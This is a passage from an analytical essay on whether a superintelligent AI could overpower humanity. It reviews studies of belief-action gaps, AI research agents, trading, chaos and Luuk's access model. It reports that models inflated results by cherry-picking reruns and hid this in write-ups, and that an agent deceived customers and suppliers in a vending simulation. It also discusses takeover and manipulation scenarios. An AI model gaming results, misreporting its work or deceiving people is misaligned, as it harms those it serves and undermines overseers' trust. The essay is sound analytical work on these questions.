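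They used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was and whether it had the key. They also worked backwards from its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is then

expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

with both expectations calculated from the decoded belief. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model believes it is in one cell and a 20% chance that it believes it is in another. Moving left is worth 5 from the first cell and 1 from the second, while moving up is worth 3 from either. Moving left is then worth 4.2 on average and moving up is worth 3, so a model that moves up has a gap of 1.2.

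The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the model's decoded beliefs about its position became less precise. The probes identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Going by these measurements, reasoning helped the model act on the information it had.

The measurements are seriously limited because a probe shows that the activations contain information about the model's position, but the model may not use it. To test this, the researchers pushed the activations in a direction associated with a particular action. The model took that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random push of the same size. Changing the written reasoning worked much better. If the model was less than 70% sure of its choice, adding a sentence in favour of its second choice always made it switch.

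The estimated values are uncertain too. Before reasoning, they predicted 29.2% of the model's actions in new positions, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2%. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so some of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may come from differences between the two fits.

The simplest evidence doesn't rely on activations: in three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. The correct answer in these cases is clear, but three are too few to show how common the problem is. The researchers also found that the model usually settled on an action about halfway through its reasoning. When it changed its preferred action, its answers to questions about the current state of the grid changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, in only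 14 of 682 cases. Revising a plan and correcting a belief seem to be largely separate processes in this model.

### Where agents' errors arise

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 17 fast systems that choose an action from a list without writing any reasoning, and GPT-6.1, which reasons before answering. The test situations came from simulated households, text games, customer service, web browsing and programming. For each situation, the researchers asked what the agent should do next and, separately, factual questions such as whether its last action had worked.

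For the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. Li and colleagues describe this as the characteristic failure of strong models.

But that statistic is less striking than it looks, because strong models answer nearly all the factual questions correctly. GPT-6.1 got every fact right in 94% of situations. If getting the facts right had no effect on its choice of action, 94% of its errors would occur in those situations, but only 85% did. GPT-6.1 chose wrongly in about 10% of situations when it had the facts right and 30% when it didn't, so understanding the situation helped a great deal.

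Many of GPT-6.1's supposed errors were also good choices. In three simulators, the researchers looked at cases where it had read the situation correctly but its action was marked wrong, and calculated how many steps each possible action would add to the task. The answer key had been too strict, since the action GPT-6.1 chose was as good as any available in 34%, 64% and 96% of those cases.

A cleaner test used 1,200 artificial situations in which the facts completely determined the right action. Each came with an ordered list of rules and the instruction to follow the first one that applied. A hypothetical shop, for example, might have to replace a parcel if it is damaged, and otherwise refund the postage if it is late. If a parcel is both damaged and late, an agent that refunds the postage has correctly noticed that it is late but applied the wrong rule.

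JEV, one of the fast systems, answered nearly all the factual questions correctly. It also chose correctly every time when it received a short list of the facts instead of the full history. With the full history, it chose correctly only 79% of the time. In about half of its errors, it skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one that also applied. When the researchers instead asked JEV about each fact separately and had ordinary code apply the rules to its answers, accuracy rose to 99.6%.

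GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 92.8% of the 1,200 situations in the same test. It had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, or about 2% of all situations. On this task, the gap between judging and acting correctly had nearly disappeared for this model, which reasons before it acts. Most of its errors came from misreading the situation.

In the simulated households, an agent has no list of rules and must work out for itself that it should find an apple before it can wash it. Giving JEV more facts about the house raised its accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, but telling it the next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16. JEV could name the correct sub-goal in only two-thirds of situations, so its apparent failures to act were often failures to plan. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 95% of the time in the same households without help.

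The customer service tests provide a better example of systems failing to act on what they know. The researchers changed one detail in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Four of the stronger fast systems answered every factual question about the changed records correctly, but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases, depending on the system.

### A lasting feature or a training shortfall?

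If the gap comes from how developers train models, it should shrink as training improves, and it seems to be shrinking for single decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and predictions of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about every case, some requesting a probability and others a decision, and checked whether a single number representing the model's degree of belief could predict all the answers.

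Some of the questions described the same choice in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability of kidney disease was above one third, or be told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm and asked whether to act. It might also be offered a bet that wins $2 if the patient has the disease and loses $1 otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 2p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above one third. A model that acts on its beliefs should therefore give the same answer each time.

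Weaker models often changed their answers when the wording changed, and many were more reluctant when the choice was a bet. These effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the study. The more capable a model was, the better its beliefs predicted its decisions. A model can still be consistent and wrong, and Smolin and Wilder tested only one-time decisions with no later consequences to manage.

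I think the evidence suggests that models make bad decisions like these because they lack the right training. Reinforcement learning and imitation both improved the small models' play in the bandit problems, written reasoning seems to have narrowed the gap in the grid world, and GPT-6.1 had almost no gap when the rules were explicit. The cause is less clear for long tasks. STOCKTAKE found large losses in models that were recent in July 2026, but it did not compare successive generations of the same model or fully separate poor decisions from poor forecasts.

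Researchers could help settle the question by giving agents the true probabilities in STOCKTAKE and by repeating the test with each new generation of models. If skill rose towards 1 while detection stayed at about 87%, the models would be getting better at using what they knew. If detection approached 100% over several generations but skill didn't improve, the gap would look much more like a lasting feature.

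Researchers could also ask agents to estimate how likely each hidden problem is and how long it would last, then give those estimates to the reference policy's planning program. If costs fell nearly to the reference policy's level, the agents had known enough but decided badly, whereas costs that stayed high would mean their beliefs weren't good enough to act on.

The third experiment would train agents on some long tasks and test them on very different ones. This experiment matters most for the claim that a superintelligence would win, because an AI could not practise overpowering humanity in the real world. If agents learned to act on their knowledge only in the kinds of task they had practised, even a very knowledgeable AI might act badly in a conflict unlike anything in its training. If the skill carried over widely, as *PaperGuide*'s small result suggests it might, there would be much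 less reason to expect the AI to act badly in such a conflict.

Even if language models continue to judge better than they act, the systems that people build from them might not have this problem. Ordinary code was enough to turn JEV's correct answers into correct actions, and an agent that can write and run programs could do the same for itself. This works when someone can state the rules for turning facts into actions. In the simulated households, JEV also needed a good choice of what to do next, and nobody has rules for making that choice in most of the real world.

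## Does skill at checkable problems carry over to open-ended goals?

In 2026 AI solved famous problems in mathematics, but in two careful tests it failed at research projects of the kind AI researchers take on every year. A proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. An open-ended goal, such as writing an important paper or building a successful company, has no such check, so whoever pursues it has to judge along the way whether things are going well. Overpowering humanity would be an open-ended goal, so AI's record in mathematics supports the claim about winning only if the skill carries over.

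### What the mathematics results show

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. On average, a result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript proves the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for objects called CM abelian varieties. Later that month, AI at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof.

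After results like these, nobody can explain AI's failures elsewhere by saying that it only repeats what people have already thought of.

The model made headway on about 9% of the problems. This low rate does little harm in mathematics, because OpenAI could keep the successes and ignore the rest. Many of the manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Mistakes can also be definite enough for people to act on them quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

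Suppose an AI produced 4,000 plans for taking over a market, and 9% of them were good. Somebody would have to pick out the good ones, and the only sure way might be to try them. Each failure would cost money and might warn competitors. A 9% success rate is therefore much more useful in mathematics, where proofs can be checked without acting on them, than in business or war.

### Inventing a training method

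*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent something as good as a recent human invention it had never seen.

The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of training language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced it, the usual methods give a model only one score for each attempt at a problem. If a model writes a 300-line program that crashes, it learns that the program failed but not which line caused the crash. SDPO also uses the error message, so one failure can teach the model something about every line. The model rereads its program alongside the message, and training moves it towards what it would have written had it known about the error.

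Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and asked them to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared each model's improvement over the existing technique with SDPO's. For example, if the existing technique scored 50 and SDPO scored 70, a new technique that scored 53 would have achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

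Sol's technique achieved 35% on a generous reading, but it slowed training. With equal training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and using the best ones. The best of ten identical runs scores, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean through luck alone. Both models recognized that this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

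By the time Epoch published the results, developers had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch tested these models too, and separately gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Model | What it knew about SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nothing | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Had memorized details | Best score of the new models, from a partial copy of SDPO |
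| Claude Fable 5.1 | Had memorized details | Tried SDPO, then dropped it after several bad experiments |
| Claude Fable 5 | Had the paper's text | Below the original paper's score |

None of them matched the original. The last three rows are more informative than the first two about whether understanding brings success, because those models already knew a method that worked, or could read about it, and still couldn't get its full benefit. Fable 5.1 resembles Ryle's chess pupil, who knows the right maxim but can't apply it. However, this is one invention in one field, and a paper often leaves out practical details that its authors know.

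### Research graded by the people who did it

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose questions with no number to improve, taking the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works on tables has shifted away from the kind the model was built for.

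An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, GPU time, and full access to the web. The papers' original authors then graded its work on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators had expected, before the results came in, that they would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

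The agent's problems began when those ideas met a setback. In the personas project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests, then spent the remaining 110 or so hours arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. This looks like a failure to act on what they knew, but the reviewers mixed the serious objections in with minor ones, so the agents may not have understood which ones were fatal.

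Both agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it instead spent its $3,000 too quickly, running out in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the questions themselves and might have preferred their own approaches. Some of the researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a superintelligence, and they disclose this. But the agents' own reviewer agreed that the papers weren't good enough, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

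*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample. A system called The AI Scientist produced a paper that passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that an earlier report on the system describes three manuscripts, of which one passed. If three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time.

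### Does better prediction earn more money?

Financial markets seem to offer a direct test of whether prediction brings success, since people profit in them by seeing what others have missed. The first question is how well AI predicts.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and AI models to estimate the chances of future events. It grades them with a version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, averaged 0.081. The best AI model, GPT-4.5, averaged 0.101, which was better than the general public. The institute's trend line projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from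 December 2025 to January 2028. If that trend held, the best AI models now forecast about as well as the best people.

But a good forecaster may make no money. A forecaster who repeats the market price will have an excellent Brier score but no reason to trade, because traders profit by being right where the market is wrong.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bill passes, and it costs 10 cents plus a 3-cent fee. The bill has a 20% chance of passing. Anna estimates 12% and Ben estimates 40%. Anna is the better forecaster, with an expected Brier score of 0.166 compared with Ben's 0.200. She doesn't buy, because she thinks the contract is worth 12 cents and it would cost her 13. Ben buys and gains 7 cents on average.

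Ben can still ruin himself by betting too much. If he stakes 30% of his money on each of a series of contracts like this one, his money will typically shrink by about 6% per bet, even though every bet is in his favour. If he stakes 8%, it will typically grow by about 2% per bet. Choosing the size of a bet is part of steering, so with the same knowledge Ben could get rich or go bankrupt, depending on how much he stakes.

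Live trading tests have so far found little connection between general ability and profit. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), Yu, Li and You had 21 language models manage portfolios for 50 days. Models that ranked higher on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, did not reliably earn more. In its Alpha Arena contest, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks in October and November 2025.

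| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

GPT-5 was one of the strongest models in the world at the time, and it lost the most.

These tests were so short that they would probably have missed a real link between ability and profit. A trader's expected profit grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows with the square root of time. An excellent trader might have an average yearly profit equal to one standard deviation of yearly luck. After 50 days, that trader's expected profit would be only 0.37 standard deviations of luck over that period, too little to distinguish from chance. Reaching two standard deviations, the usual threshold for taking a result seriously, would take four years. The tests do show that great general knowledge didn't protect these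 models from heavy losses.

An overall ranking can also hide large differences between fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in 11 fields, including trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although the researchers considered it bad at software engineering.

### Running a vending machine for a year

Business simulations reduce the role of luck because researchers can repeat them. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee, finds suppliers by email, orders stock and sets prices. The benchmark's second version lasts a simulated year.

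The scores rose quickly from one generation of models to the next. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the second version with an average of $574, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, reached $5,478 in November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged $4,967 that month, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026. But Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, roughly eight times Opus 4.6's score.

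Opus 4.6 also promised customers refunds that it didn't pay and lied to suppliers to get better prices. An agent willing to deceive people has more ways to win, though this advantage may not last once its customers and suppliers find out.

During the year that Vending-Bench covers, the agent sees its sales every day and can change a price that isn't working. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can keep to a purpose over thousands of steps more than whether it can cope without feedback. The rising scores are good evidence that agents are getting better at long tasks, but they don't prove that agents have closed the gap between judging and acting. That gap was still large for some models in STOCKTAKE, the supply simulation, in July 2026.

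### Missing feedback or a lag?

One explanation for the contrast between mathematics and research is that training needs quick, reliable feedback, which open-ended goals don't provide. A model learning to prove theorems can make a thousand attempts while a computer marks each one. An AI company could also run a thousand six-day research projects at once. At $3,000 each, they would cost $3 million, which a large company could easily afford. But if an expert needed two days to grade each paper, grading them all would take about eight working years of expert time.

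The grades would be unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from comparing tasks within AI research, which keeps the subject the same. Prime Intellect had agents train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps and knew that a better one existed. An agent on a task like this can make a change, count the steps and try again. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment of this kind by Prime Intellect among those in which agents beat the human baseline. In their own study, agents failed at deciding for themselves what would count as a good result.

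Epoch's test fits less neatly, because the models had a score to improve and still did badly. But each measurement required a training run, and random variation could hide a small improvement. A score may help an agent only if the agent can check it often and tell real differences from random variation.

The other explanation is that open-ended skill is arriving later, and that more training will supply it. METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a later report on Anthropic in which METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably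 came from AI's own contribution to research. METR found no bottleneck that would stop this from continuing.

These impressive trends mostly concern work that someone can check. Sol could do software tasks that take people days, but it achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. METR did not think Sol could fully automate AI research.

Results on ordinary office work are more relevant. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks from Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. By October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In an earlier, smaller trial, a model had failed every task that one Epoch researcher gave it, but the two trials used different tasks, so we can't calculate a rate of progress from them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested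 the next versions and four other models, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Of Epoch's newer models, GPT-6 Astra did better at the training task than Sol had, but Astra already knew the answer and Sol didn't. Its higher score therefore isn't good evidence for a lag, because we can't tell from it whether newer models are better at inventing things. A fair comparison would need an invention that none of the models had seen.

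The two explanations are compatible. The gap may exist because feedback is scarce, and it may close as fast as developers find substitutes. SDPO is one substitute, since it extracts more information from each failure. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study might be another. If they can recognize good research, developers could use their verdicts as a reward and train agents on thousands of projects without waiting for human experts. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers the reviewers judged were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. Researchers could test the reviewers on a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers, without revealing who wrote them.

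For now, AI researchers get around this problem by supplying the judgement themselves. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. This arrangement can greatly speed up AI progress even if no AI is good at open-ended goals on its own. But an AI working secretly against its makers couldn't rely on them to tell it which of its plans were bad.

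## How far chaos, experiments and access limit what understanding can achieve

An AI could judge its plans by predicting where each one would lead, or by trying things and seeing what happened. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict, however intelligent they are. Trying things takes time and requires access to the world.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results. Jeffrey Heninger worked through an example for AI Impacts, the research group that Grace founded. A player tries to keep a ball bouncing for as long as possible between three round disks at the top of a frictionless pinball table. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least 5 cm.

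Suppose the ball's path is off to one side by a tiny distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets its surface at an angle that differs from the expected one by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, and the ball then travels at least a distance L to the next disk. When it arrives, the error is at least

d × 2L/R = d × (2 × 5)/2 = 5d

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and at least 5¹²-fold, or about 240 million times, over 12 bounces. An error the width of an atom becomes 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

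| Error at launch | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| Width of an atom (0.1 nanometres) | 12 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely lets the player predict only about four more bounces, because the error grows fivefold with each bounce and so 625-fold over four. Thinking harder doesn't extend the prediction, because the rules are simple geometry that the player already knows.

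Because a pinball is so heavy, quantum mechanics allows it to be placed more precisely than the width of an atom, the limit Heninger gives. For an 80-gram steel ball, the limit is nearer 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. But this hardly helps the player, who would need ten million times more precision to gain ten bounces.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) note in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less accurately than historical averages do. A superintelligence with better instruments could forecast further ahead, but each extra day would require a large improvement in precision.

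Such an AI might also not always know when to stop trusting its forecasts. Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that no algorithmic agent can verify, in every case, how far ahead its predictions will hold. This limit applies to methods that must work in every case. Weather forecasters have learned well enough how far ahead they can predict by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

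### Steering without long forecasts

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even though nobody can predict a dozen bounces. Heninger explains that professionals win by keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the table. They catch it with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers.

A player who could nudge the ball between bounces would do better still. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd prove a limit on this kind of control. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each bit a controller learns about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed blindly.

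In Heninger's game, the error grows fivefold with each bounce, which adds log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of uncertainty. To keep up, the controller must receive at least that much information per bounce. To keep the ball's path within a band 1 mm wide, it has to measure the path to within 0.2 mm before each bounce and correct it. A good camera could measure that precisely. With these corrections, the ball might stay between the disks for hours, whereas even a ball launched with atomic precision would be lost after 12 bounces if its path were never corrected.

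This is a strong reply to the argument from chaos, but it depends on access, because the controller has to see and touch the ball at every bounce. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) similarly argues that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust the seeding every day. An AI that released a rumour and then lost its internet connection could no longer steer it, like a player who can only launch the ball.

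Chaos rules out some of the more elaborate takeover stories. In one that Heninger criticizes, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, and the effects spread until somebody builds the factories the AI wanted. No intelligence could plan that chain in advance. But an AI could choose a plan that works in most of the ways events might turn out, just as a casino makes money every year without being able to predict a single spin of the roulette wheel.

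Manipulating people doesn't require predicting exactly how each of them will respond. Heninger thinks that parts of the brain are chaotic, and that even the best possible copy of those parts would stop matching the original within about a second. If so, an AI couldn't rehearse a long conversation on a copy of someone and expect the real person to respond identically. But fraudsters manage without such a copy, by using approaches that work on enough people and dropping the targets who become suspicious.

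People could also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If a guard rolls dice to decide which of two doors to watch, even a perfect psychologist has at most a 50% chance of choosing the unwatched one. This works only when all the options are reasonably good, so a chess player who chose moves by rolling dice would lose despite being unpredictable.

Heninger himself doesn't think chaos would put people on equal terms with a superintelligence. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had argued that people with specialized AI tools could compete with one, because detailed prediction matters less for long-term goals. Heninger considers this unlikely, because people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where chaos is present.

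### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues place chaos within a longer list of limits on any superintelligence:

- Physics. Nothing can send information faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.
- Real time. Living things, economies and the weather change at their own speed, so an experiment on them can't be hurried unless a simulation is precise enough to replace it.
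- Physical manipulation. Building something takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible.
- Observation and control. Every measurement has limited precision, and no agent knows the complete state of the world.
- Complexity. Some problems take too much computing to solve exactly, as with generalized chess.
- Logic. Some problems are beyond any program, including the one that keeps computers from running AIXI exactly.

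They concede that the list doesn't easily show whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Some of the limits are also so loose that they would not protect anyone from an AI. For example, erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt could in theory power about 350 billion billion erasures a second.

The need for experiments matters much more, because it affects how quickly an AI could develop something new. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it would slow an AI down. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopper would still spend an hour in the shop, so the whole trip would be only 2.5 times faster.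 No vehicle could make it more than three times faster.

They then list ways for an AI to shorten the hour in the shop. It could find the answer in existing data, replace a slow test with a quicker one, or run many rough tests at once. It could also build something that works whichever theory is true. In their example, engineers gave GPS satellites one clock that allowed for Einstein's theory of relativity and one that didn't.

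Their main historical case is Einstein. Astronomers tested general relativity during the 1919 eclipse, but it had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain, so careful thinkers didn't have to wait for the eclipse to accept the theory.

Other discoveries did have to wait for experiments. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) points to the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. The theory didn't fix the particle's mass, so nobody could have worked it out from the theory alone. Medicine has similar delays. Chemists need days or weeks to make a candidate drug, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years.

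Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, whose scientists kept finding faster methods and finished two years early. That saved only about 13% of the planned 15 years. The scientists mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years, after their methods had improved, and this is better evidence for an AI's prospects than the early finish.

### Luuk's model of intelligence, knowledge and access

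Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, built a model to separate the effects of intelligence from those of knowledge and of access, which he calls control. Knowledge is whatever an agent can look up without running new experiments or gaining new permissions. Intelligence is how often an agent's proposed ideas pass a test, compared with those of another agent with the same knowledge and computing power.

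Luuk scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and access (C) from 0 to 1 and sums up an agent's impact as

I × K × C + K × C + C

The first term covers new discoveries, the second covers applying known methods, and the third covers what an agent can do just because it is in control. A brilliant, well-read prisoner with I = 1, K = 0.8 and C = 0.05 has an impact of 0.13, compared with about 1.22 for a dull, ignorant dictator with I = 0.2, K = 0.3 and C = 0.9.

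These results follow from how Luuk wrote the formula. Access multiplies every term, so it was bound to come out as the most important factor. Luuk says the formula is a way to keep track of the three factors, not a calibrated law. The formula also leaves out how the prisoner might talk a guard into opening the door, which Luuk treats as a separate step.

His calculation of how much intelligence speeds up discovery is more informative. An agent has a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r are productive. With probability β, its intelligence score, it picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of choosing a productive one is therefore

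β + (1 − β) × r

The speed-up is the stronger agent's chance of choosing a productive hypothesis divided by the weaker agent's. Suppose the stronger agent scores 0.9, the weaker one scores 0.1, and 10% of hypotheses are productive. The stronger agent chooses a productive hypothesis 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 91%, of the time, and the weaker one does so 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, of the time, so the stronger agent is about 4.8 times faster.

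| Productive hypotheses | Tests per success, stronger agent | Tests per success, weaker agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 1.1 | 10.0 | 8.9 to 9 |

Intelligence makes little difference when most ideas work. As good ideas become rarer, the speed-up approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, but can't exceed it.

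### What delays do to a faster agent

Luuk then ran simulations with 100 real hypotheses, some of which an agent could test only after confirming others. In the four cases below, the agents started with 10% of the facts and faced nine useless hypotheses for every real one. A physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Two of the cases, one digital and one physical, also required authorization to test ten hypotheses that many others depended on. This made those tests 20 times slower in the digital case and five times slower in the physical one.

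Luuk's time units are arbitrary. If a digital test takes an hour, the average times to finish are as follows.

| Case | Weaker agent (0.1) | Stronger agent (0.9) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no delays | 90 hours | 10.5 hours | 8.6 |
| Digital, with delays | 146 hours | 51.5 hours | 2.8 |
| Physical, no delays | 365 days | 41 days | 8.9 |
| Physical, with delays | 421 days | 77 days | 5.5 |

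Slow experiments hardly changed the stronger agent's relative advantage, but they lengthened its lead from about three days to almost eleven months. Authorization delays shrank the relative advantage. In the digital case, they made the stronger agent take 4.9 times as long and the weaker one only 1.6 times as long. Luuk concludes that such delays disproportionately slow superintelligent agents.

The delays slowed the stronger agent more only in proportion, because it needed so little time to begin with. They added 41 hours to its time and 56 hours to the weaker agent's, and the stronger agent still finished almost four days earlier. But both of Luuk's agents needed the same authorizations. If people required them only of AI systems, the delays would help people much more than we would estimate from his figures.

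Luuk also recommends keeping dangerous knowledge away from AI and says the simulations support this, but the main results don't. The stronger agent took 10.5 hours in the digital case where it began with 10% of the facts, but 13.1 hours in another where it began with 70%. The two cases also differed in other ways. Luuk reports that a further comparison that held those differences fixed found that agents with less initial knowledge took longer, though they also ended at different levels.

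Luuk acknowledges that digital systems are the weak point in his argument. An AI can test software attacks in seconds, and some systems let anyone with the right password act at once. He therefore recommends putting physical steps back in, such as a key that someone has to turn or a second person who has to approve a transfer.

His critics could reply that every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find. Luuk answers that it would also need enough access to use the flaw, and would have to act before the defenders responded. Recent results make the critics' claim about flaws more plausible. Genewein and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI's AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, all of a kind that lets a user with limited rights gain more. The AI also drafted patches for them, so the same skill can help defenders.

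### Where the ceiling comes from

The ceiling of 9 follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. Since β is a probability, it can't exceed 1, and an agent that already chooses well 90% of the time has almost no room to improve. The definition therefore almost guarantees that raising β from 0.9 to 1 will bring little gain. Luuk finds that it speeds up discovery by only 2% to 12%, and takes this as a sign that more intelligence would add little.

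The weaker agent's score matters far more, and nobody knows what people would score against a superintelligence. If people scored 0.009, the ceiling on the speed-up would be 100, and if they scored 0.0009, it would be 1,000. The ceiling rises without limit as the weaker agent's score approaches zero. The actual speed-up rises with the ceiling only if productive ideas are also rare, because otherwise a weak agent often succeeds by luck. Such ideas may well be rare in drug discovery, where chemists could in principle make roughly 10³³ different molecules.

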